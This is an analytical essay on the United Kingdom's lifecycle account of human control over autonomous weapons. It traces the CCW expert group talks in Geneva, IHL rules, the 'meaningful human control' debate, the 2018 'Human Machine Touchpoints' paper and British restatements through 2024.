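# The United Kingdom's lifecycle account of human control over autonomous weapons

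## What do states disagree about when they discuss human control over weapons?

The United Kingdom's lifecycle account of human control holds that people control an autonomous weapon through decisions made over its whole life, from policy and design through testing and deployment to use, and not only when it strikes. British diplomats presented this argument to a United Nations expert group in Geneva in August 2018 and have defended versions of it since. Other states, and the campaign groups that follow the talks, also want people to keep control of weapons, but they disagree about the stages at which people must exercise it.

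### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. One example is the close-in defence gun that some warships carry against incoming missiles. After a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it fires when its sensors detect something that moves like a missile. The sensor readings that trigger its fire are called its target profile. Typical elements of a profile are shape, radar signature, speed and direction, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. These weapons are contentious because the person who activates one does not choose the particular object it will hit, or the exact time and place.

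The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. The definition excludes an aircraft that only navigates by itself, a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to a human. The ICRC finds that, apart from mines, armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to attacking missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can step in. It worries that armed forces are now loosening these limits.

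### The treaty and its expert group

States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its parties add protocols to it on particular kinds of weapon. There are five so far (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), including one that bans blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016, the treaty's review conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, which has worked on the subject since 2017.

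Both the group and the review conference decide by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but at the November 2026 conference Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, called the result a veto for Russia and the United States over any binding rules.

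On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted, by consensus, a report containing elements for a possible future instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described them to delegates the following week, in a session transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a common description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's lifecycle. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

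Russia and Austria must both be able to accept any wording that survives this procedure, but states can accept the same words, such as "human control", while meaning different things by them. In 2018 the group agreed that human beings must retain responsibility for, or control over, weapons and the use of force. The ICRC called this the common ground on which states could build. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegations were still arguing seven years later about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

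### The law that governs an attack

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. Three relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to aim at military objectives and not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

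These duties fall on states and on the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks, not on weapons. A machine may run a process that resembles a legal test, such as firing only at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but a commander still has to judge whether the attack is lawful. The parties to the CCW accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The expert group went further in 2023 and said that control is needed to uphold all three rules, in a passage the ICRC quoted to the UN Secretary-General. States disagree about whether the existing law is enough; Russia and the United States say it is, while others want new rules, according to Reuters' interview with the chair, published in ThePrint.

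Legal reviews and the targeting cycle come up constantly in the debate. A legal review is a state's check, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, that it can lawfully use a new weapon. The targeting cycle is the sequence of military steps from a commander's objective, through target selection and planning, to the strike and the assessment afterwards. A review concerns a type of weapon, whereas the targeting cycle leads to particular uses of force. Much of the dispute is about how far careful work on a type of weapon can count as control over a particular use of it.

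### In the loop, on the loop

Military writers often describe human control by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot fire until they approve the target. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that the Reaper drone worked this way, releasing weapons only on the flight crew's command. A person is on the loop when the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with a supervised defence gun on a ship. When nobody can approve the target or stop the weapon, people are out of the loop.

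These labels are useful, but they cover only the time around the strike. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics and former Royal Air Force chaplain, objects to loose talk of people dropping out of the loop. In *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he points out that even a highly autonomous aircraft would need armourers to fit its bombs, engineers to maintain its sensors and software, air traffic control, and above all a chain of command answerable for how it is used. He describes the aircraft as a small part of a large human system, but that does not mean anyone in the system has looked at the specific target it is about to hit.

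The labels also don't show how well the person is placed to judge. An operator who approves every target in half a second, trusting what a screen shows, still counts as "in the loop". The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from dissatisfaction with this kind of control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum conditions: the operator and planners must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a positive step to start the attack, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. An April 2016 background paper, which Richard Moyes prepared for the CCW's expert meeting, traced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find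 it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without understanding or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. "Meaningful" marks the threshold that these premises imply. Article 36 conceded that the word is vague, as "appropriate" or "effective" would be, until someone specifies what the control consists of. Some states took up the phrase in the CCW, as did an open letter by AI researchers, and the ICRC was still using it in November 2026.

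### Control over the attack, or over everything that leads to it

The words "individual attacks" have been more divisive than "meaningful". The campaign group Article 36 argues that they follow from the structure of the law. The rules on precautions apply to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Whether something is a military objective, and what advantage would be gained by destroying it, depend on the circumstances at the time. It concludes that people must exercise legal judgement over each attack, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement.

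The argument allows for some autonomy. The group accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and it does not claim that existing law puts a very narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon may do. It fears that the meaning of "attack" will broaden. If a weapon can operate for a week across a province, its users will be tempted to call the whole week a single attack and make a single legal judgement about it, based on broad expectations of the outcome. Individual strikes that would be unlawful on their own could then go unnoticed. The group also denies that national legal reviews are enough, because they apply tests that depend on what counts as an attack, and the weapon under review may be changing that.

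The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know which object will trigger it, so the user must judge in advance whether every strike that might occur would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that period. Nobody can do that unless the area, the duration and the kinds of target are tightly limited.

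The opposing view is that control belongs to the process as a whole. By the time anyone activates a weapon, other people have already determined much of what it will do. Designers have set its target profile, testers may have established how it behaves in bad weather, and lawyers and commanders have restricted where and against what it may operate. If the weapon is well understood and its limits are narrow, its use may be tightly controlled even though the operator has little left to decide. Lee supports this view by arguing that neither IHL nor the traditional ethics of war requires continuous human control of a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September 2026 meeting that human control is important to compliance with IHL but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Under that position, a government could place control at any stage it chose.

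Both camps think the earlier stages matter. The campaign group's list of the elements of control begins with predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which is a matter of design, and the campaign also extends accountability to the people who produce and maintain the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended the lifecycle requirements in the group's July draft, especially those on realistic testing, as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". But it also defended a separate requirement of human judgement and control. The camps agree that good design and testing make a commander's judgement about an attack better informed. They disagree about whether design and testing also allow the commander to judge less, which critics fear a process-wide view will come to mean.

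### The British position before August 2018

The UK promised human control over weapons but defined "autonomous" very narrowly. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A Foreign Office minister repeated the pledge in a parliamentary debate that year, as a guarantee of human oversight, authority and accountability, and added that a person always set the parameters of any automatic mode in defensive systems. Lee observes that this was not a promise about individual engagements. Military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which the Ministry of Defence did not expect to see in the foreseeable future. A weapon that found and struck its own targets without such understanding fell outside the definition,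 so the government could say it had no plans for autonomous weapons without ruling out much that anyone was likely to build. The campaign group Article 36 made this criticism in *Shifting definitions* (2018). The 2011 doctrine note had said that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human, would be "entirely legal" if its control system could be shown to have assessed the IHL principles appropriately, though it described this as technically very hard. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence asked for a definition closer to the one other countries used, and the government refused.

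The promise therefore did not specify what the control consisted of. Under the *Rolling Text* (2025), a later working draft from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. By that standard, setting parameters would not amount to much control. The UK's position shifted somewhat in 2018, when a Ministry of Defence concept note suggested treating autonomy as a matter of degree and weighing the work of machines against direct human control. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this and urged the government to specify what control people must keep when force is applied to particular targets, at particular places and times. The UK's working paper of August 2018 described human control at length, but spread it across the weapon's whole lifecycle. Does spreading control in this way strengthen or weaken people's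 control over an individual attack?

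## What did the UK argue in its 2018 working paper?

The UK submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints* to the expert group's second session of 2018, held from 27 to 31 August. *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018) reports that representatives of more than 82 countries attended. The agenda had four items: military uses of the technology, the characteristics of autonomous weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, and options for a response. The UK wrote mainly about the human element, but started from the trouble states were having with the weapons' characteristics.

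By August 2018 the UK was urging the group to start with human control and leave definitions alone, though less than a year earlier it had wanted the group to settle them. In December 2017 the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, or FCO (2017), wrote that this had been its consistent view, and that the group should work on definitions of both the weapons and meaningful human control. The April 2018 session produced neither definition. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, offered delegations four ways to characterise the weapons, but they still disagreed about whether lethality was essential and even about whether such weapons already existed, according to the UN's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018).

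### The argument, step by step

Jayanti and Avin (2024), in *It Takes a Village*, a chapter from a Cambridge research project on who is responsible for autonomous weapons, quote and paraphrase the paper's main claims. Set out as premises, the claims are:

1. States may never agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is.
2. They can avoid that dispute by discussing human control, whatever technology a weapon uses.
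3. People exercise control throughout a weapon's life.
4. British procedures already build in control and accountability at the various stages.

The UK concluded that the group should seek agreement on "what elements of control over weapon systems should be retained by ...", as quoted by Jayanti and Avin. It also concluded that existing international law was sufficient for the "design, delivery, operation, regulation and disposal" of weapons, as quoted by UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns for British support of the United Nations.

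The UK wrote that "debated definitions and characteristics" may "never reach consensus". The quoted passages give no argument for this prediction, though the April session had made it easy to believe. The UK had contributed to the difficulty on 10 April by again offering the group its own narrow definition, which few other governments shared. When the discussion was about control, the UK did not have to defend that definition.

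The UK also used the lack of a definition to argue against a ban. In *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Beck (2018) quote British statements that a ban on "an undefined concept" would be "counterintuitive and impractical". This argument is in some tension with the working paper, because if states can specify the human control they require without first defining the weapon, they can presumably write a binding rule that requires it. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on such a rule at the same session. In its September 2018 briefing on killer robots, UNA-UK said the paper had usefully shaped the discussions and might signal a softening of British opposition to international action. But UNA-UK also quoted the UK's response to the proposal, that it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate".

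The UK said it preferred a "technology-agnostic" focus on control because this would direct attention to the "key elements influencing legal, ethical and technical considerations". It had already told the group in April that what mattered was "the level, nature and decisiveness of human control over critical functions", rather than the technology. (In these talks, critical functions are selecting and engaging targets.) This is the best supported step in the argument, because the duties in IHL fall on people. It makes sense to ask what people must do, and the answer should not go out of date whenever sensors improve.

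It still does not get rid of the disagreement over words. In 2018 the chair circulated a list of terms that delegations had used for the human role. Its four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns could be combined into 192 phrases, from "maintaining substantive human participation" to "preserving a minimum indispensable extent of human decision". States also cannot ignore technology altogether, because a person's control over a weapon depends partly on whether its behaviour is predictable. The group wanted further study of weapons that learn by themselves.

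The UK supported its claim that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life by describing its own approach. Jayanti and Avin report that the UK called this approach "human-centric, through-life" and applied it to acquisition, deployment and operation, and to the Defence Lines of Development, the Ministry of Defence's checklist of what a new capability needs besides equipment, such as training and doctrine. Kayser and Beck quote the UK as saying that its framework sets out "various perspectives from which human control should be considered and influenced". This shows that people make important decisions at every stage, which hardly anyone in Geneva disputed. To show that people therefore control a particular use of force, the UK also needed to claim that the earlier decisions determine closely enough what the weapon does in the field, but the published quotations do not include that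 claim.

The UK mostly asserted that existing procedures already supply human control. It wrote that it "already operates a robust framework" for ensuring that any new weapon "can be used legally under IHL", and that it tests weapons for compliance with international law at several stages of development. This describes legal review, which can show that forces are able to use a weapon lawfully but does not ensure that they will. *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018) reports that Knut Dörmann, then the ICRC's chief legal officer, said on the opening day of the session that reviews must work to ensure human control but do not constitute it.

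The paper also draws a conclusion about all states from British practice. Even if the British framework is as robust as the UK believes, other countries may not have one like it. Delegations at the 2018 sessions remarked that they could hardly judge the quality of legal reviews when states had published so few. The UK has kept to this part of its case. In a 2023 statement, it told the group that accountability measures run through a weapon's lifecycle, "from concept" to the decision to deploy it.

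### "Touchpoints" before the paper

The word "touchpoints" in the UK paper's title was already in use. *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing for the April session by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, urged states to identify the "touchpoints" of human and machine interaction through which people could exercise the necessary control. The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban treaty, put the word in quotation marks, which suggests that it had taken the term from someone else.

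The campaign gave four examples: how designers encode certain features as target objects, how users set the area of operation, how long the weapon may operate, and whether a person can intervene to end the operation and recall the weapon. Only the first is purely a matter of design. The other three limit a particular use of the weapon, and a commander might set them differently each time. The campaign wanted states to use these touchpoints to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had. It also ruled out the reading that critics would later fear, writing that control applied only through design and at initial deployment would fail to meet the obligations commanders have for each attack.

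The chair used the word differently. For the April debate on the human element, he prepared a slide with four "touch points in the human-machine interface". They were research and development, testing and review, deployment under a chain of command, and the weapon's use, including any decision to abort. These are phases in the life of a weapon, and only the last one or two are close to a specific attack. Estonia also used the word in April when, according to Kayser and Beck, it told the group that the most critical touchpoint was perhaps the decision to use the weapon in conflict.

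By the time the UK adopted the term, "touchpoint" could mean either a limit that someone places on an attack or a phase in which an institution does its work. The UK used it in the chair's sense. The two meanings overlap when a phase produces a limit, as when a design team restricts a target profile to radar emissions of a certain kind. But a phase can also produce no limit. For example, a weapon may go through years of development and still reach its users with no restriction on the area it can search.

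### Two cycles in one title

The subtitle of the UK's paper refers to "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". In the development cycle, officials decide that they need a type of weapon, engineers design it, testers and lawyers examine it, and the armed forces bring it into service. It may later be modified in light of experience. The targeting cycle leads to a particular attack. NATO's version for planned attacks has six phases. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, explained them to delegates at a side event in April, which Digital Watch covered in *The human-machine relationship* (2018). In the fifth phase, mission planning and force execution, a unit prepares a strike and carries it out, and in the sixth the results are assessed.

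The UK joined the two cycles by placing them on the chair's slide, which delegates had nicknamed the "sunrise". Acheson (2018), reporting from the session in *Human control for human rights*, wrote that the UK kept the chair's phases and added "national policies" at the beginning and "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" after use. The first addition extends the development cycle back to before a weapon exists. The two cycles meet in the second, because damage assessment is the last step of the targeting cycle and the lessons go back to the people who write policy, design weapons and train their users.

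Combining the two this way is reasonable, because early choices carry over into every later strike. Suppose a navy develops a defence gun once and keeps it for thirty years. A well-drawn target profile makes every engagement safer. If the engineers draw it too broadly, the fault is present in every engagement, and no amount of care at the final step will fully make up for it.

A force may go through the development cycle once for a type of weapon but repeat the targeting cycle thousands of times as circumstances change. For example, a radar that was isolated on Monday may have refugees' tents beside it on Thursday. The UK's diagram shows "use" once, like every other stage, so it leaves open whether people make one judgement each time they deploy a weapon or one for each attack it carries out. The campaign group Article 36 and its opponents disagree on this point.

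### What the UK wrote about the moment of engagement

The most direct passages concern the fifth phase of the targeting cycle. Kayser and Beck attribute them to both the working paper and a British statement of 28 August. The UK wanted the group to help establish which functions must remain under human control and which "could be delegated to machines operating under other safeguards". It also called for more work to define when a machine could take over "specific phase 5 activities".

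The UK treated planning and carrying out a strike as tasks that people might partly hand over, and it left the conditions for doing so to later discussion. This is more candid than the rest of the argument might suggest, because the UK did not claim that good development work had settled how much control people need over a strike. It also did not specify the "other safeguards". They could be tight limits on area and time, which would preserve a good deal of control over each attack, or simply the testing and legal review that a weapon has already passed.

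The paper also described a general division of labour, in which computers are vital for processing huge amounts of data and humans are vital "for understanding context and evaluating consequences". One could use this to make a strong case for human judgement close to the strike, because context keeps changing until the weapon hits something. The UK was making a point about effectiveness, to support its claim that military organisations will always need a combination of people and machines.

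The UK sounded firmer in its spoken statements. It told the group on 28 August that a human must direct the application of lethal force and will always be accountable for the decision. In April it had said that some minimum level of human control is always required, however complex the environment, and that only a human can assess and apply the principles of IHL. But it described human control as the ability "to influence decisions on the use of lethal force". An engineer who sets a target profile influences every strike the weapon makes without deciding on any of them. The word "direct" is only a little stronger, since a commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for six hours has in some sense directed force.

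These positions are compatible if the commander makes the legal assessment before launch and the machine then acts within the limits that the assessment assumed. The commander's control then depends on how narrow those limits are. Neither Kayser and Beck nor Jayanti and Avin quote a passage in which the UK set any limits, required a person to approve each target, or required that a person be able to stop the weapon. The framework included a "use and abort" stage, so the UK evidently counted stopping a weapon as one way people control it, but including that stage does not set a minimum requirement for it.

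The quotations also contain no rule about trade-offs between stages. A government could read the framework as adding testing and policy requirements to the judgement a commander must already exercise in each attack, in which case it can only strengthen control. It could also read the framework as allowing thorough testing to make up for limited supervision, and reduce the commander's role accordingly. The UK's reference to delegation under "other safeguards" suggests the second reading but does not commit the UK to it.

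### The sunrise diagram in the group's report

The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the group's final report, contains a longer version of the chair's slide, with six numbered touchpoints, two more than in April. The table compares them with the UK's list, as Acheson described it, and includes the tasks that delegations associated with each stage.

| Stage in the group's report | UK list | What people do there |
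|---|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | National policies | Set policies and rules on weapons development; decide whether to procure a weapon |
| 1. Research and development | Research and development | Write and train the software, build the hardware, and give operators a means to intervene |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testing, evaluation, verification, validation and review | Show that forces can use the weapon in accordance with IHL, where feasible in all likely scenarios |
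| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Deployment, command and control | Train the users; set and adjust the mission; decide when and where to use force |
| 4. Use and abort | Use and abort | Activate and monitor the weapon, follow the situation, and override the weapon if necessary |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Battle damage assessment / lessons learned | Establish accountability, which may need records that others can audit |

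Stage 5 here, the assessment after use, is different from the "phase 5 activities" that the UK thought a machine might take over. Those activities belong to the targeting cycle and fall mostly under stages 3 and 4.

The two lists match closely, but the longer version did not come only from the UK. In April, some delegations had already proposed a stage before development and another after use. The wording also differs a little. Damage assessment establishes what a strike hit and whether it worked, while lessons learned are meant to improve future use. When the group discussed the final stage, delegations were more concerned with accountability. They also discussed adding training to the third stage, and the report includes it there. The heading for testing no longer includes "review", and the chair's summary of the August debate placed legal reviews under research and development, which is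 even further from the strike than testing.

The chair drew a solid line on the slide to show that national frameworks could cover every touchpoint, while international or industry regulation might reach only some. This suited the UK's view that human control depends mainly on national procedures. The group's agreed text specifies little about what must happen at each stage. States agreed that the human responsibility they had affirmed "should be considered across the entire life cycle". On the moment of engagement, they agreed only that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", to the extent possible or feasible, if IHL required it.

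The group also discussed the concern that control weakens when it is spread over many stages. In April the chair had noted only that accountability could run through all the stages. In his summary after the August session, he wrote that distributing control among the touchpoints "does not mean a dilution of responsibility", because accountability is present at each. He wrote the summary on his own responsibility, so states did not adopt this position. His point is also narrower than the critics' concern, because an army can name the person responsible for every stage of a weapon's life and still have nobody who judged whether a particular strike was lawful.

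One of the weapons that delegations discussed in 2018 was an anti-tank artillery round whose users control only the choice of target area. The round releases two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and otherwise self-destructs. Nobody can direct the munitions or call them off after their release, so there is no way to abort at the "use and abort" stage. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries. The delegation that presented it argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a conventional explosive shell. If that is right, design and testing had made the weapon less dangerous to whatever was near the target without giving the gunners any say over which vehicle it struck.

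## How has the UK restated the argument since 2018?

The UK restated its lifecycle account every year from 2020 to 2024. The stages hardly changed, but the government changed how much it promised and how it described what people must do at each stage.

### Responsibility and dignity

In 2019 the expert group agreed on a set of guiding principles, the first of which is that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Governments sent in written comments on them the following year. The group's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, found six recurring points of agreement in the comments, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that publishes an arms control yearbook. These included that the principles apply to a weapon's entire life cycle and that the group had more work to do on the type and extent of human involvement. Two years after the UK's working paper, then, governments had still not settled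 how much control people need at any stage.

In its commentary, the UK treated human control as central to the group's work and proposed that industry take a larger part in the talks. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots highlighted both points in a November 2020 letter to the Defence Secretary, which the campaign group Article 36 published as *Letter to the UK government*. The proposal about industry fits the lifecycle account because companies make many of the decisions about design and testing.

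The UK also submitted an expert paper that year, *The human role in autonomous warfare*. In 2018 the UK had defended human control largely on grounds of law and military effectiveness. The paper added moral reasons, "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity", with the caveat that it "should not be read as a formal representation of UK policy".

These two reasons make different demands. Responsibility requires that someone answers for the outcome, and a government can arrange that at some distance from the strike, by naming the official who approved a design or the commander who ordered a mission. Dignity is harder to satisfy from far away. The usual argument is that a machine wrongs the people it kills if no human being has considered whether they, in particular, should die. An engineer who drew up a target profile ten years earlier has not considered them. Neither has a commander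 who sent a weapon to search a whole valley without knowing who was in it. Anyone who takes the argument seriously has a reason to want human judgement close to the attack, and better testing does not make that reason go away. (It has much less force for weapons that only attack missiles or radars.)

In later papers the UK still discussed responsibility, usually calling it accountability, but no longer mentioned dignity. The word appears in neither its 2022 proposal for a manual nor its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

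The expert paper also claimed humanitarian benefits for "automating some tasks within the targeting process". In 2018 the UK had only asked which of these tasks a machine might take over. The campaigners asked what experience supported the claim, and later complained that the government's reply offered little beyond a general statement about compliance with IHL.

### The promise of January 2021

The campaigners had also asked whether policy was changing. General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, had speculated on television that an army of 120,000 might one day include 30,000 robots. On 4 January 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) answered that its policy on fully autonomous weapons had not changed. It wrote that British weapons would always operate under human control and that "no UK weapons systems will be capable of attacking targets without this".

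The first part repeats Lord Astor's 2013 pledge almost word for word. The second goes further because it concerns what a weapon can do, whatever orders its users have. The promise would rule out a drone with a mode for attacking without human control, even if standing orders forbade anyone to switch that mode on.

The ministry did not define "human control", so it is unclear how much this promise rules out. Two paragraphs later, it urged the expert group to study how people and machines interact "from development right through to end use". If control at any of these stages is enough, a weapon is under human control once an engineer has set its target profile, and the promise excludes almost nothing that anyone would build. If a person must decide on each target, the promise might exclude even a ship's defence gun in automatic mode. The ministry presumably meant something in between.

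In the letter, the ministry also asked states to exchange good practice "mapped against this lifecycle", which would give the group a framework for applying its guiding principles. This request grew into the UK's main proposal of the following year. The ministry also opposed any binding instrument that hampered legitimate technology.

### From control to involvement

In November 2021, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on military AI, the UK's position was, according to UNA-UK, "comparatively more ambiguous" than before. The government settled on new wording in June 2022, in an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry now held that it would be unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous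 weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign thought it significant that the government still recognised a limit on what machines should do, but thought the policy lacked detail.

The annex made the British position easier to compare with other countries' positions. It sets a condition for weapons that find and strike their own targets, a class of weapon that the narrow 2018 definition had left out.

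The condition is looser than the old promise, however, because a person can be involved in something without controlling it. The context also decides what kind of involvement is appropriate and when it should happen, which loosens the condition further. A weapon that defends a ship in open sea might need very little involvement once somebody has switched it on, while one that searches for vehicles to attack near a town might need a great deal. This flexibility is sensible, but nobody can tell from the policy alone whether a given weapon meets the condition.

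The ministry's technical staff also use the phrase. Boardman and McNeish, scientists at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, use it in the title of their NATO paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They note that some military AI systems are reportedly already in operational use while governments are still working out how to regulate them.

### A manual made of questions

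In August 2022 the UK proposed that the expert group produce a manual, an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, with agreed best practice for each stage of the lifecycle. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022) names three models: the Montreux Document on private military companies, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on war at sea. All three are non-treaty documents that explain how existing law applies to a new or difficult subject, which suited a government that saw no need for new law.

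The UK attached an outline adapted from the sunrise diagram in the group's 2018 report. The outline begins with a summary of the law. Its other main headings consist almost entirely of questions, and the table gives some examples.

| Heading | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Political control | How should states set policy on autonomy, and who should challenge it, and when? |
| Research and development | How do project teams identify the constraints a weapon needs? How do they allow for accountability at the point of use? |
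| Testing and evaluation | What failure rate is acceptable? What happens to the test results if a system goes on learning, or if maintainers adjust it? |
| Training and planning for use | How do users learn to trust a system to the right degree? How does training prepare them for uncertainty and a heavy workload? |
| Legal reviews | How much must reviewers understand about a system? Does machine learning call for a new review? |
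| Deployment and use | Does the weapon need operational limits? When might a commander want to abort? Where must there be human control? |
| Analysis | Did people use the weapon as intended, and was accountability possible? |

The UK had rearranged some of the stages since 2018, giving training and legal reviews their own headings and placing legal reviews just before deployment. "Use and abort" was no longer a separate stage, and the decision to abort became one of several questions about deployment.

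The last of the ten questions under that heading is where human control "must" be "present or absent", and what degrees of control are necessary. In writing "must", the UK concedes that people have to exercise control at some particular point. The more surprising word, "absent", may refer to cases such as an incoming missile that arrives faster than a sailor can react, where waiting for a person would lead to deaths. This question is the central disagreement in Geneva, and four years after its first paper the UK was still asking it without proposing an answer.

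The opening summary of the law is much more definite. The UK wrote there that distinction requires "the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement". To assess whether an attack is proportionate, the person deciding on it must first appreciate its context and object. Weighing the military advantage is qualitative and subjective. Attackers may use an autonomous system to help them take precautions, but they cannot hand the duty over to it.

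Together, these statements partly answer the question about deployment. If proportionality requires a person to understand the context of an attack, people must exercise judgement near enough to the attack to know that context. The campaign group Article 36 makes a similar argument. But the UK did not draw this conclusion, and it did not say how long a single attack may last or how wide an area it may cover.

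The UK also proposed to deal with ethics stage by stage, so that it would not become an "intangible catch-all". This is a good way to handle concerns such as research methods or bias that testers can look for. The dignity of the people a weapon kills would presumably belong under deployment and use, but none of the ten questions under that heading raises it.

The UK called the outline a "handrail" for discussion and left the conclusions to the treaty's parties. It suggested that sub-groups of states draft the sections, and possibly that a separate panel of 15 to 20 experts, independent of their governments, study the real effects of autonomy in weapons. If states could not agree, the UK said, the manual could set out several methods, provided that each allowed overall compliance with IHL. Such a manual might report that one country makes a person approve every target while another relies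 on testing and a limited search area, and treat both as good practice. It would then describe what governments do without setting a minimum level of control. The UK was still recommending the manual in 2024.

### Control, accountability and governance in 2023

The UK made several statements to the expert group in 2023, each on one topic. In *Characterization of LAWS*, it asked the group to describe autonomous weapons in general terms rather than define them, because a definition might draw "arbitrary lines" unrelated to compliance. In *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, it welcomed the acceptance in nearly every proposal before the group that IHL applies in full. By then the UK had also proposed draft articles with other states.

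The third statement, on responsibility and accountability, is the most directly relevant to the lifecycle. In it, the UK government called for a clear account of "the means by which human control is exercised", including the nature and limits of that control. It said the level of human involvement would vary, but people had to be able to exercise judgement over a system's outcomes.

The last stage of accountability that the UK listed in this statement is the decision to deploy. The UK did not list decisions people make while the weapon is operating, although some limits would still apply during use through the rules of engagement.

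The following year the UK reused the sentence about human control but replaced "control" with "governance". It now called for a clear account of "how governance is exercised" and of the nature and limits of that governance. Governance is the broader term, since a ministry can govern a weapon thoroughly through committees, standards and audits while nobody controls where it strikes on a given occasion. The change may reflect only a drafter's preference, because the UK used "control" prominently elsewhere in the same document. Still, it shows how easily a lifecycle account can substitute one idea for the other.

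### The 2024 clarification

The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024 after the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject, is the fullest British statement of the lifecycle argument since 2018. In it, the UK responds to a criticism that the earlier texts had not addressed directly, saying that readers should not take the lifecycle approach to mean that "command accountability is being shifted on to developers".

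It explained the developers' part as follows. The armed forces give developers a specification, and it must ensure that the user can rely on the weapon "in a way that supports accountability". Several checks are supposed to make the user's reliance reasonable:

- technical standards, and an analysis of which tasks to give to the machine and which to people;
- acceptance tests and rigorous trials in the field;
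- compliance with national and international law;
- training for the people who will use the weapon.

These checks also have to cover later changes to the weapon, how people use it or the environment it operates in. The 2023 list ended at deployment. Once the weapon is in the field, accountability lies with its trained operators and with the commanders at every level who are responsible for the campaign.

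On this account, the early stages of the lifecycle support the commander's decision. A developer who meets the specification gives the commander grounds for trusting the weapon, and the commander is then accountable for the decision to use it. The clarification settles who is accountable for an attack, but not how much a commander must know and decide about each attack, which critics had also asked.

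The UK went some way towards that in its passage on control, which said that context-appropriate involvement "must result in meaningful human control". The UK thus adopted the campaigners' phrase as a requirement of its own standard, which involvement alone would no longer meet.

However, the UK set its own standard for the phrase, requiring enough control to satisfy British policies and ethical principles and the UK's obligations under IHL. Only IHL exists independently of the government, and states disagree about what it requires. The UK also left out the campaigners' words "over individual attacks".

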